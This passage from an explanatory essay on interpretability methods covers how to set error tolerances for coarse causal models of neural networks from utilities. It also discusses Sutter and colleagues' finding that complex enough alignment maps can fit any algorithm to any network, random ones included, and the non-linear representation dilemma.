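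We can set a tolerance more directly from utilities. If utility depends only on the output, then two effects within ε of each other in total variation have expected utilities that differ by at most ε times the difference between the best and worst utilities. If naming the wrong city costs at most $1 and we can accept an expected loss of 10 cents, a tolerance of 0.10 is small enough. If the worst output deletes files worth $10,000, the same acceptable loss requires a tolerance of 0.00001.

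Someone still has to choose the acceptable loss, but the person who bears it can do so without knowing anything about activations. A researcher who publishes a partition for others often doesn't know those users' utilities. Rischel and Weichwald recommend a general measure of resemblance for that case, and suggest that someone who knows the task should test the coarse model on it directly.

They also describe a game that gives such a measure a practical meaning. One player secretly flips a coin to decide whether to show an outcome from the real system or from the model, and the other estimates the probability that it is real. Total variation has a similar interpretation. At a distance of 0.10, the best possible guess about the source of a single output is right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

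### When a small error proves little

A small α shows that a coarse model predicts effects well, but not that the network is organised around the coarse model's variables. We can get cells with small diameters from any network, even one with random weights, by sorting its effects into buckets 0.10 wide, but cells defined this way only restate the effects.

The partition is more informative if the rule that assigns activations to cells doesn't use their effects, such as a rule based on which side of a flat boundary an activation lies. If the cells then have small diameters, we have discovered something about the network. But this works only if the rule is simple, because Sutter and colleagues proved that a complex enough map can match any algorithm to any network that solves the same task.

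Each map rewrites an activation in new coordinates, some of which should hold the value of a variable in a proposed algorithm. To test a map, researchers run the network on two inputs, copy those coordinates from one run into the other, convert back to an ordinary activation, and check whether the network's top answer matches the algorithm's answer after the same change.

The theorem assumes that different inputs always give different activations, that there are countably many possible inputs, that some activation at each layer produces each possible output, and that the network's layers can accommodate the algorithm's steps in order. The proof uses the fact that an activation identifies the input it came from. A complicated enough map can therefore look up, as if in a huge table, the value the algorithm's variable would have on that input and store it in the chosen coordinates. After a swap,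 the map back only needs to pick an activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires, and one always exists.

Practical maps can come close to this. Sutter and colleagues tested language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order of the names. With flexible nonlinear maps, the swaps gave the predicted answer every time in models with random weights, which can't do the task. This result was on held-out examples, so ordinary held-out testing didn't expose the problem either.

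On another task, one of the algorithms stayed near 50% accuracy even with nonlinear maps, apparently because the maps weren't flexible enough. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data.

Sutter and colleagues note that the problem doesn't arise if we allow only linear maps. In the largest model, the accuracy of the linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained, so the maps' success reflects something about the network.

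Even a linear rule needs enough data. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can divide up to 4,097 points in general position into any two groups. With only 1,000 activations, a researcher could therefore find a linear rule that separates any two cells, even cells assigned by coin flips. A rule fitted to coin flips would do no better than chance on new activations, so a linear rule needs to be tested on activations the researcher didn't use to fit it.

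Linearity is also an assumption about how networks store information, and it is sometimes wrong, as the loop of weekdays in Llama 3.1 suggests. We may miss real variables if we allow only linear maps, but we can find variables that aren't there if we allow any map. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They point out that researchers who train classifiers on activations had the same argument earlier and never settled it.

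A researcher can avoid choosing one limit by reporting how complex the map has to be. In the model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage of training, including before training began. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later, so the map needed for a coarse variable became simpler as the model learned. For a partition, a researcher could find the simplest rule whose cells stay within the tolerance on new activations, then repeat the search on the same network with random weights. If the rule for the trained network isn't much simpler, the cells' small diameters are no evidence that the network learned the variable.
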